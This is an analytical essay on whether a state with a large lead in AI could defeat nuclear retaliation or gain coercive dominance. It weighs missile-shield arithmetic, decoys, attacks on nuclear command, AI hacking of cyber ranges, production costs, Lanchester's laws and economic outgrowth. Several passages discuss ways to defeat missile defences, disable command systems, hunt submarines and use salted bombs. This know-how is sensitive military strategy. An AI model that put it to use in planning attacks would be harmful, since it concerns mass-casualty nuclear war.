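Decoys would be the rival's best way past a midcourse shield, because they travel inside the missile and survive a first strike whenever it does. Suppose three single-warhead missiles escape a first strike and the United States has 44 interceptors. If it fires 14 interceptors at each warhead and their failures are independent, the chance that any warhead gets through is less than one in 20,000. But if each missile also releases 13 convincing decoys, there are 42 objects to shoot at, and the United States can fire only one interceptor at nearly every object. The chance of stopping all three warheads falls to about 17%.

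A country could counter interceptors in orbit by launching many missiles at once from a small area. Stein and colleagues describe a variation in which the country launches its silo missiles first. The satellites overhead use up their interceptors on those missiles, and mobile launchers farther along the satellites' path fire through the resulting gap. This would work much better in a planned attack than in retaliation, when many of the launchers might be destroyed and the survivors might be unable to communicate with each other.

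A country could also attack the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors in orbit. Russia has deployed Peresvet, a laser for dazzling satellites, with at least five divisions of mobile missiles, and could use it against interceptors too. But all these weapons are on the ground, so an attacker could target them in its first strike. The nuclear weapon that American officials say Russia is developing for use in orbit would be harder to destroy in time, but using it would also ruin many satellites belonging to Russia and its friends.

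Other weapons avoid missile defences. One is Poseidon, Russia's nuclear torpedo, but at 100 km per hour it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 km. Deterrence does not require speed, but the delay would give the attacker time to hunt for the torpedo, or to threaten what remained of the rival's country unless the rival called it off. Poseidon also needs a submarine or a base to launch from, and the attacker would have tried to destroy those first.

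A nuclear weapon hidden in the attacker's country before the war would avoid these problems. But the government that hid it would have to trust a few agents abroad with it for years, and its discovery could start the war it was supposed to prevent. It would also deter only an attacker that suspected it existed. Still, even an attacker with much better missile defence could never be sure that no weapon was hidden on its territory.

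In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, argue that the United States should prepare many different ways of striking back. They doubt that modifying existing weapons would be enough, since even a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade. They believe constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate in a way a rival would find unacceptable, at the risk of an arms race. A missile shield is visible and takes years to build. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that even the Trump administration's optimistic three-year schedule for its Golden Dome shield would leave a rival time to expand its arsenal or sabotage the project.

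### Why attackers want to disable nuclear command

Hundreds of nuclear weapons may depend on a few leaders, a limited number of warning sensors and the links between them. Disabling this command system looks easier than destroying every weapon, and it would not require finding missile submarines. A cyberattack might disable it without killing anyone.

A short interruption in command could defeat part of an arsenal. A government that could not give orders for half an hour would lose its silo missiles before it could launch them on warning. The interruption would do much less against submarines at sea, which could wait hours or days and then fire. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore treats an attack on command mainly as a way to gain time to hunt down the remaining weapons, which agrees with Fearon's view that the effect would be temporary.

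Fear of such an attack is also why Golden Dome's first stage concentrates on protecting American leaders. Protecting them makes retaliation more certain, because they are the people who would order it.

### Why the order might still get through

Nuclear powers have planned for the loss of their leaders and communications since the 1950s. As one precaution, their armed forces keep important nuclear systems off the public internet. Some of the equipment is also old and unusual. Until 2019, an American system for sending orders to nuclear forces stored data on eight-inch floppy disks.

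Computer systems isolated from outside networks can still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant in Iran and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. But it took years to prepare and did not stop the Iranian programme. An attacker trying to prevent retaliation would have to disable its target much more completely and time the attack to the minute.

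Redundancy makes it harder to cut off command. A government can send the same order from bunkers or aircraft, over satellites, landlines and several kinds of radio. The United States kept a command aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990 in case an attack destroyed the commanders on the ground. An attacker with a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent routes would have a 59% chance of blocking all five. A shared weakness, such as the same faulty software on every route, would help the attacker, but the attacker would have to know that the weakness was shared.

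Some governments also delegate launch authority so that their forces can retaliate even if the leaders are killed. Eisenhower secretly gave certain American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But delegation also means that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

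The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a partly automatic system that entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

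A surprise attack in peacetime might come before anyone had switched Perimeter on. But an attacker could not safely assume this, because outsiders do not know exactly how the system works today. Uncertainty about such systems protects the defender even if some are less capable than their reputation suggests.

Killing a rival's leaders may also defeat the attacker's purpose. A country that wants its rival to surrender needs someone who can agree to surrender and make the submarine crews obey. If the leaders are dead or cut off, the crews may follow earlier orders to retaliate, even after the attacker has won everything it wanted.

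### What AI hacking shows about nuclear systems

Cyberattacks have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that strategists expected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, RAND, 2026) attributes this to the difficulty of predicting what an operation will do, working within complicated secrecy rules, and assembling enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease mainly the shortage of experts, which he thinks has been the biggest constraint.

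AI's hacking ability improved quickly in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a hacking test on a small, weakly defended network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had compromised a much harder simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no planted way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

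At that price, a government could run thousands of attempts against copies of a rival's software. The result also matters for the ordinary networks around a nuclear force, such as those of contractors that supply parts and maintain equipment. Generous and colleagues list stronger supply-chain attacks and new methods of disrupting command and control among the ways AI could threaten nuclear forces.

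But the simulated network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A nuclear command system has people watching it, and an intruder may have no connection to it. The attacker may also be unable to get the specialised equipment it would need to practise on. Most importantly, preventing retaliation means blocking every route for a launch order at the same moment, whereas a hacker can succeed against a company by finding one way in.

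Pimpale also thinks hackers are unlikely to take over launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects AI to be more useful for finding flaws that could confuse or delay the defenders, or make them doubt their sensors. A few minutes of doubt might be enough if the attacker's missiles arrived in ten minutes. But strange failures during a crisis could also convince the defenders that an attack had begun, and lead them to disperse their launchers or fire.

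Of Sulmeyer's three difficulties, predicting the effect matters most for a disarming strike. An attacker cannot confirm that a hidden flaw will stop a launch order without triggering the flaw and revealing it. A routine repair might also remove the flaw, or the defender's own AI might find it first, so the attacker would not know whether it still worked until after launching its own warheads.

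## The argument that advanced AI would supply a decisive weapon

AI could defeat nuclear retaliation only through other weapons. It might, for example, design drones that can sink nuclear-armed submarines, plan the factories that make them and write the software that steers them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. This makes the argument for AI harder to refute than the argument for any single weapon, because a flaw in one design matters less if AI can soon supply a better one. But it also gives the argument more steps, any of which could fail.

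### Five premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Lead: one state gets far ahead of its rivals in AI.
2. Research: its AI greatly speeds up military research.
3. Production: it turns the new designs into deployed weapons before its rivals adapt.
4. Retaliation: together, these weapons reduce nuclear retaliation to a level its leaders will accept.
5. Trust: the leaders trust the weapons enough to use them or threaten to.

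Aschenbrenner makes the boldest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He imagines a billion superintelligent scientists, and robot factories that multiply until they can produce millions of missile interceptors. He admits nobody knows the limits of science, but writes that "no godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage". In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he suggests a lead of a few months could be enough if AI improved explosively.

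*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a much weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, about what is possible rather than what is likely. Amodei is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold against an AI equivalent to a country of geniuses. Such an AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. In a footnote he urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their deterrents more secure, and warns that nobody knows which defences would work.

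Pimpale gives the most detailed version of the argument and does not assume superintelligence. In his scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, and helps engineers with much of the rest. Every weapon in the scenario builds on technology that engineers already understand, and AI's role is to make those weapons cheap enough to build in huge numbers.

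### How far ahead one country could get

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. The gap in computing hardware looks larger. Amodei thinks China is several years behind in making the most advanced chips in large quantities.

The number of chips a country has limits how many copies of an AI it can run. If China had a tenth as many chips as the United States, it could run only one copy for every ten American ones, even with an equally capable model. However, many of the American chips would be serving ordinary customers.

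A country with better AI could extend its lead by using it to build still better AI, but rivals could also catch up by copying its methods or training their own models on the answers of its models. Pimpale notes that rival companies, including the Chinese firm DeepSeek, soon copied the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. He expects governments to guard such secrets more closely once they see them as military, but he also thinks a longer race would favour China, which has more industrial capacity.

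The gap between the two countries' released models may be misleading, because a company in either country can use a stronger model without releasing it.

If AI made research ten times faster, the leader would make nearly six years of ordinary progress in seven months. If it made research 50 times faster, the leader would make 29 years of progress. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks months could be decisive. But a rival that reached the same AI seven months later would then work just as fast, so it would reach each later advance only seven months after the leader. The leader would have to build and use its weapons within those seven months, or widen its lead.

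### Proofs, proteins and AI research

The best evidence that AI can speed up research comes from mathematics. Pimpale points out that AI models have already made new discoveries there and in physics.

Mathematics needs no laboratory, though. A computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI can find its own mistakes and try again. Protein design is closer to weapons work because somebody has to make the protein and test it. AI has made progress there too. Pimpale cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped researchers look for new drugs.

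Even if only one AI-designed protein in nine worked, a biologist could tolerate the failures, because a laboratory can test many proteins at once. Missile engineers can run far fewer tests. The United States has tried to hit a target with its main homeland missile defence system only 20 times since 1999.

A lead would grow fastest if AI could take over AI research. Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than any previous applicant on an engineering test that the company often gives to job candidates. He also warns that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Research requires still more, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will succeed. Military research would be even harder to hand over to AI, because weapons tests are much slower and more expensive than experiments on a computer.

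Forecasts of when AI will be able to do this differ widely. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI more capable than any human might be only a year or two away, although many of its effects on society could take a few years longer. Pimpale expects AI to automate a significant share of software and hardware design only in the mid-2030s.

Pimpale expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days, a forecast that already looks too slow. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. The premise about research is therefore fairly safe for software and theory, but nobody yet has comparable evidence for anything that engineers have to build and test.

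### When an interceptor costs less than a missile

Pimpale returns to his example of a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile to show how AI could favour the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, a rival could spend $1 billion on 1,000 extra missiles and the attacker would need to spend only $100 million to counter them.

The example assumes that the interceptor's price falls by a factor of 100, whereas Pimpale expects AI to cut military costs by a factor of ten. The rival's costs may fall too. If the attacker's costs fall by a factor of a, and the rival's by a factor of d, the cost-exchange ratio becomes 10 × d / a.

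| Fall in attacker's costs | Fall in rival's costs | Interceptor | Missile | Attacker's cost per $1 of missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| 10 times | None | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 times | None | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| 100 times | 10 times | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| 10 times | 10 times | $1 million | $100,000 | $10 |

A tenfold saving only brings the attacker level with its rival, and the attacker falls behind again if the rival makes the same saving. The difference between the two countries' costs is what matters, so the premise about production depends heavily on the premise about one country's lead.

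The ratio also depends on how many interceptors each missile requires. If a missile releases ten convincing decoys with its single warhead, and the attacker fires four interceptors at every object, the attacker needs 44 interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, they cost $4.4 million, so the ratio again favors the rival. Pimpale hopes that lasers could expose the decoys by nudging each object, since a light balloon would move more than a heavy warhead.

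Pimpale's evidence that AI could cut costs comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% pays for making and launching the products. If AI made all the research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. To cut total costs tenfold, the companies would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80%. A hundredfold cut would require production costs to fall by 97 to 98%.

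Some of that is plausible, because production costs include engineers' salaries and expensive components. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers testing and design costs, which the maker must recover from a small number of sales. Paperwork and security clearances add to the cost of military products.

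But the same example shows that mass production can cut costs without AI. A $10 billion design effort adds $227 million to the price of each interceptor if a country buys 44, but only $100,000 if it buys 100,000. Cheaper design therefore saves the least per weapon in the enormous fleets that the plan requires, where the price depends mostly on metal, fuel, electronics and factory work.

Pimpale gives more realistic prices elsewhere. He expects an American ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, so four would cost $12 million. That is less than the $20 million the American Physical Society allowed for an additional North Korean missile. But each interceptor now sits in a silo costing about $21 million, and AI would do little to reduce the price of digging and concrete. Four interceptors with their own silos would therefore cost $96 million. Pimpale suggests grouping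 interceptors to share that cost, but grouping would also make them easier to destroy.

### Factories, rockets and test ranges

The plan's 100,000 orbital interceptors show how much depends on production. Pimpale estimates that they would cost about $20 billion, assuming that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 to make and another $100,000 to launch. That works out to $200,000 per tonne in orbit, far below the figures for Starlink satellites and the American Physical Society's interceptors.

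| Cost per tonne in orbit | Cost of 100,000 interceptors |
|---|---|
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $20 billion |
| $3 million (Starlink) | $300 billion |
| $32 million (American Physical Society) | $3.2 trillion |

The United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence, so it could probably afford the fleet at Starlink's prices by spreading the cost over several years, but it would struggle at the physicists' price. The lower estimate also depends on a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,600 on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket.

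Launching the fleet would take time even with unlimited money. A Falcon 9 carries about 17 tonnes, so launching the whole fleet would take nearly 6,000 flights, many times more than SpaceX has ever flown. Starship, the company's much larger rocket, should carry about 100 tonnes, which would reduce the number to 1,000 flights, or almost one a day for three years. Most of an interceptor's weight is propellant, so factories would also have to supply tens of thousands of tonnes of it.

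Experiments take time as well. Suppose a weapon needs six years of design, two of testing and two to set up a factory. If AI did all the design instantly, the project would still take four years instead of ten. This is an example of Amdahl's law from computer science, under which the slowest steps limit the gain from speeding up the others. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. He also warns that manufacturing relies on practical skills that workers learn on the job and rarely write down.

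Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could build more robot factories. Their value would depend on how quickly they could copy themselves. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or ten years if a factory takes a year to copy itself and ten months if it takes a month. No factory can yet copy itself without human workers. If one could do it in a month, most of these objections about production would no longer be convincing.

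Pimpale estimates that breaking out would take two to five years, but the lower end looks too optimistic even on his own assumptions, because he allows three to five years to build the missile defences that the plan relies on. Both estimates are also much longer than seven months. If the rival stayed seven months behind, then by the end of a three-year project it would have had AI as good as the leader's was at the start for at least 29 months.

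The rival could use that time to design decoys, look for flaws in the attacker's software and make its own weapons cheaper. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States could probably not undermine China's deterrent even if it reached AGI first. China has its own AI companies, so it could keep the outcome of a first strike uncertain and use the time gained to improve its forces.

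Amodei thinks countermeasures will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, so a country without it could not match the leader's drones or cyberattacks. That may be right for contests between similar weapons, such as two drone swarms, but it is less convincing for nuclear retaliation, because the defender has already built its warheads and may need only a few of them to reach their targets.

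### What no AI could do

Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, objects to arguments that allow AI any power consistent with the laws of physics. He compares them to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He says a rival worried about an AI taking over its nuclear command network could disconnect the network from everything else. He admits he doesn't know what the rival could do if the AI could also brainwash the people who run the network, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the rival's five worst problems.

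Fearon thinks that assuming an AI would have unlimited powers makes it impossible to choose a sensible policy. Under that assumption, racing to build the AI would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with it. The only rational course would be to destroy all such research everywhere.

This is a strong objection to Hendrycks and colleagues' suggestion that superintelligence might produce weapons nobody can foresee. It also weakens Amodei's worry about AI influencing the people who operate nuclear weapons, because the AI would have to influence enough people at every surviving weapon, including submarine crews who receive few outside messages for months. The objection applies much less to Pimpale's plan, which needs a great many satellites and interceptors but none with extraordinary capabilities.

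Fearon also argues that some things are beyond any AI, such as predicting a truly random choice. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a route of attack, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. A country could protect its missiles in the same way. An American plan of the late 1970s would have shuffled 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. If the shuffling were random and well hidden, a guess that a particular shelter held a missile would be right only about 4% of the time, however intelligent the guesser.

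The attacker could still aim at all 4,600 shelters, so with randomness the attacker would have to buy more weapons. That is poor protection if AI has made weapons cheap, and none against a sensor that can see inside the shelters.

Fearon suggests protecting launch orders by encrypting them with printed tables of random codes. If crews keep each table secret and use it only once, no computer can break the code, because every possible message of the same length fits the intercepted text equally well. An enemy would have to steal the tables or block the signal.

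AI also cannot exactly predict events that depend on a vast number of small causes. Fearon's examples include next week's winning lottery number and whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months ahead. An attacker whose lasers needed clear skies over a rival's submarines could not choose the attack date a year in advance. It would have to get everything ready and wait for clear weather, which would give the rival more time to notice.

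In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a RAND working paper that Fearon cites, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon (2025) look for firmer limits in the laws of physics and in computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Some physical limits would matter in a war. For example, sound travels through seawater at about 1.5 km per second, so a sonar pulse takes about 100 seconds to reach a submarine 75 km away and return, however powerful the computer that analyzes the echo.

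Some problems are too complex even for very fast computers. Suppose each truck in a group carries either a missile or a dummy, and the only way to find the missiles is to check every combination. Sixty trucks have about a billion billion combinations, and each extra truck doubles the number. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more trucks in the same time.

According to Fearon, Geist thinks this kind of result guarantees that AI could not combine sensor data well enough for a splendid first strike. That claim is too strong, because an attacker may not face the hardest cases. It also assumes that no fast method exists for a large family of hard problems, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The limits described by Fearon and by Geist and Moon show that AI could not be all-knowing, but an attacker might succeed without an all-knowing AI.

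### Imperfect weapons and hurried defenders

An attacker can accept failures in one weapon if another makes up for them. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, and the attacker's leaders want an average of no more than 0.1 warheads to get through. If the first strike misses 5% of them, the missile shield has to stop 99.7% of the survivors. That requirement falls to 98.3% if the strike misses 1%, and to about 83% if it misses only 0.1%. Better sensors for the first strike can therefore make up for a mediocre shield. But an average of 0.1 could still mean close to a 10% chance of losing a city.

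Proponents also reply that defenders have always had time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike if it had suddenly acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. In reality, each improvement arrived slowly enough for the other side to protect its forces.

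Some defences take a very long time to build, which is the best reply to the claim that the Cold War proves retaliation will always survive. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in the design in 2035, replacing the submarines could take longer than exploiting the weakness.

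But a defender can respond without building a new submarine. It can disperse its existing forces and adopt launch on warning within days, and add decoys within months. The attacker has to finish its sensors, drones and interceptors before its plan can work. A short race therefore does not always favour the side with better AI. However, launch on warning would make an accidental war more likely.

Some emergency measures are less useful than they sound. In a footnote, Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, where enemy submarines could not follow. Lake Qinghai in China covers about 4,400 square kilometres. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a submarine 3.6 km away, so a little over 100 such charges would cover the lake. That would require many large warheads, but it would be far easier than searching an ocean.

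A country that feared it could no longer deliver its warheads might also build salted bombs, nuclear weapons designed to produce extra radioactive fallout. It could explode them on its own territory, where missile defences couldn't stop them, and let the wind carry the fallout abroad. Pimpale thinks this threat could deter even a country far ahead in AI, because the fallout could kill tens of thousands to millions of people there. But most of the fallout would land near the explosion, so carrying out the threat would kill far more people at home than abroad. The country ahead in AI could also try to destroy the bombs first.

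### Whether leaders would trust the plan

Most of the replies do not overcome Fearon's objection that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. AI might produce better simulations of one, but simulations rest on assumptions. Without data from real attacks, leaders would find it hard to tell whether the AI's estimates were more accurate or only more persuasive.

Cheap weapons would help with part of this problem. To be 95% confident that an interceptor works at least 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. The interceptors for those tests would cost $210 billion at the current price of $70 million each. At $100,000 each, they would cost $300 million, plus $3 billion for target missiles at $1 million each. Fearon is therefore too pessimistic if he means that an attacker could test almost nothing. An attacker could shoot down thousands of its own missiles, and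 follow a rival's submarines for months to see how often it lost track of them.

The attacker could not test how the rival would behave under attack. Perfect results against known decoys would be weak evidence of success against decoys the rival has kept secret. The attacker could follow every submarine it knows about and still not know whether a nuclear weapon was hidden somewhere else. Practising openly would also show the rival what to counter.

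Fearon adds that AI hacking could make all complex military operations less attractive. A commander whose weapons failed would not know whether the cause was an accident or an enemy, and might doubt the rest of the force. If both sides faced this problem, each might be slightly less willing to start a war. The effect would be the opposite for a country that could find every flaw in its own systems while exploiting its rival's.

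An attacker would need less confidence in its weapon to threaten a rival than to strike it, provided the rival believed the threat. A rival might give in if it faced a 90% chance of being disarmed, even though the attacker's leaders would never accept a 10% chance of losing their cities. But the rival could make the same calculation, conclude that the attacker was bluffing, and refuse.

### Where the two camps disagree

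If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. They are not independent, because very rapid progress in AI would make most of them more likely, and a longer lead would leave more time to build the weapon. The calculation is still useful, because impressive evidence for one premise can make the whole argument look stronger than it is.

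The main disagreement is no longer about the premise on research. Fearon says his case does not depend critically on when AGI arrives, and he is willing to discuss superintelligence. Like Pimpale, more or less, he expects AI's most important military effect to be on how efficiently countries produce weapons, but he denies that producing them more efficiently would let a country escape nuclear retaliation.

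The dispute is therefore mostly about production and trust. Pimpale thinks a country with better AI could build and improve its weapons faster than its rival could respond. Fearon thinks the rival would have too many cheap ways to respond for any leader to be confident of having dealt with them all. Whether the premise about retaliation holds depends largely on who is right about production, because enough satellites, drones and interceptors could overcome many of the technical obstacles.

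The premise of a sufficient lead in AI may be the weakest part of the argument when applied to China, which has strong AI companies and could be only months behind the United States. Russia has almost no AI industry, so the United States and China already have the kind of lead over it that the argument requires. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia will become economically and militarily obsolete unless another country supplies it with AI, and argues that the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. But Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China, and China might well supply it with AI rather than let the United States disarm it.

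The most useful new evidence would be about how long manufacturing takes, which AI solving another mathematics problem would not show. If a country used AI to design a new missile or satellite and had thousands of them working within a year, Pimpale's estimate of two to five years would look much more realistic.

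## Gaining dominance while nuclear deterrence still holds

A state that could not prevent nuclear retaliation might still use a large lead in AI to get much of what it wanted from a nuclear rival. Hendrycks and colleagues call this subnuclear dominance. The state could win conventional wars, build an economy that no rival could match, or make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on powerful states but that it "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion".

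### Four competitions in conventional war

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues at RAND, 2026) examines how AI would affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

They expect large numbers of cheap weapons to become more competitive with small numbers of expensive ones. A pilotless aircraft needs no ejection seat or pilot training, and it can sit in storage for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's summary of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, gives an estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would.

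AI will help armed forces find their enemies by quickly combining data from many sensors. But it could also run what the researchers call "fog of war machines", software that directs swarms of decoys, sends fake radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead. They think a side that invests in deception can prevent its enemy from gaining a decisive advantage in finding its forces.

They still favour mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and local ones choose how to achieve it. They don't expect one central AI to command everything, or every swarm to decide for itself, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other does not, and a cleverer computer doesn't change that.

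Hackers currently have the advantage in cyber conflict because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. According to a January 2026 study whose findings were reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, AI could help defenders more than attackers in the long term by removing flaws before anyone uses the software, though attackers will always get in sometimes. The study came out before AI models showed that they could break into a hardened company network by themselves. Its forecast could still hold in the long term, but defenders may fare badly for some years first.

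The study gives little support to the idea that the country with the best AI would easily dominate a capable rival. Cheap weapons favour the country with the factories to make them, and deception helps the weaker side. But the study advises the United States to assume that its enemies will be sophisticated and quick to adapt, so the findings apply less to a rival with almost no AI.

### The Lanchester square law

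The case for quantity relies partly on equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. Suppose one side has A units, each of which destroys α enemy units per hour, and the other has B units, each of which destroys β. The two sides then lose units at these rates:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and the square of its numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force both shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If each unit on one side is ten times as good, the other side needs √10 (about 3.2) times as many units to match it.

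In the study's main example, 300 excellent jets fight 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone. Each side's strength is the effectiveness of one aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft, so the jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, even though the jets destroy more than two drones for each jet lost.

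The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet fighter faced the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. The researchers suggest this is about the biggest advantage anyone could have over a sophisticated rival. That may be right for rivals at a similar level of technology, but Aschenbrenner imagines a leader decades ahead. The weaker side would need ten times as many units to offset a hundredfold advantage.

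The square law assumes that every unit can see and shoot at every enemy, that losses build up gradually, and that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. If units can fight only one at a time, or fire blindly into an area, a linear law applies, and a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. Some analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5.

| Law | Units needed to match tenfold quality | Units needed to match ninefold quality | Cost of matching ninefold quality, if each unit costs 4.7 times less |
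|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3.2 times as many | 3 times as many | 64% of the better force's cost |
| Power of 1.5 | 4.6 times as many | 4.3 times as many | 92% |
| Linear | 10 times as many | 9 times as many | 191% |

Whether cheap drones are worth the money therefore depends on which law is closer to the truth, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. All three versions also leave out much of what happens in real battles. Allied pilots often attacked Me 262s during takeoff or landing, when the jets could not use their speed. A surprise missile attack can destroy aircraft on the ground, and small drones may not have the range to reach the battle. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past wars, warns that combat models rest on a "base of sand" because there is so little evidence about how combat works. The law explains why numbers can beat quality, but it is a poor way to predict who would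 win a war over Taiwan.

### Drones in Iran and Ukraine

In 2026 the United States failed to achieve its aims in a war against Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, according to *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (Scharre 2026), the Arabic translation of an essay on how new technology threatens American military superiority. Yet Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and it still controlled the Strait of Hormuz months later. The essay argues that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and its enemies. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla 2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with help from AI. But the United States did not invade, so the war shows the limits of bombing more than the limits of conventional superiority.

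The war was also expensive for the stronger side. NDTV's *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat* puts the price of a Patriot interceptor at about $4 million and that of an Iranian Shahed drone at $7,000 to $35,000, so each interception cost at least 114 times as much as the drone. According to the same column, Ukraine makes and launches 4 million drones a year, while the US Army buys 50,000 and plans to buy 340,000 in 2027. Ukraine has used its drones to fight Russia almost to a standstill, even though Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer territory, but in these two larger wars they have mostly helped the weaker side hold out.

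Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that drone swarms can restore the attacker's advantage if commanders have a clear plan for using them. One of the places he considers is Kaliningrad, which is part of Russia, so an American victory there might provoke a nuclear response.

A lead in AI would also take time to reach the battlefield. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the example. Weisiger expects both sides to destroy equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply would limit what better AI could achieve. He also thinks AI would make well-prepared defences even harder to break.

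Conventional superiority would be most useful in places that a nuclear rival cares about but does not control. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of China using AI-assisted targeting to disable American forces in the Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could lose such a war without facing invasion itself, and might decide that Taiwan was not worth a nuclear war.

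### Outgrowing a nuclear rival

A country could also try to become so rich that its rivals no longer mattered. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how this might happen. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more workers, which then produce more output, so growth itself speeds up. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ has reached this size by time t:

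Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

The constant k is the same for every economy, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the others, trading together, have 40%. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the others have grown only 2.5-fold and the leader has 86% of the total. When it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. The most serious objection is that rivals can copy technology much more easily than the leader can invent it. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else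 only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, including blocking profitable sales by its own companies.

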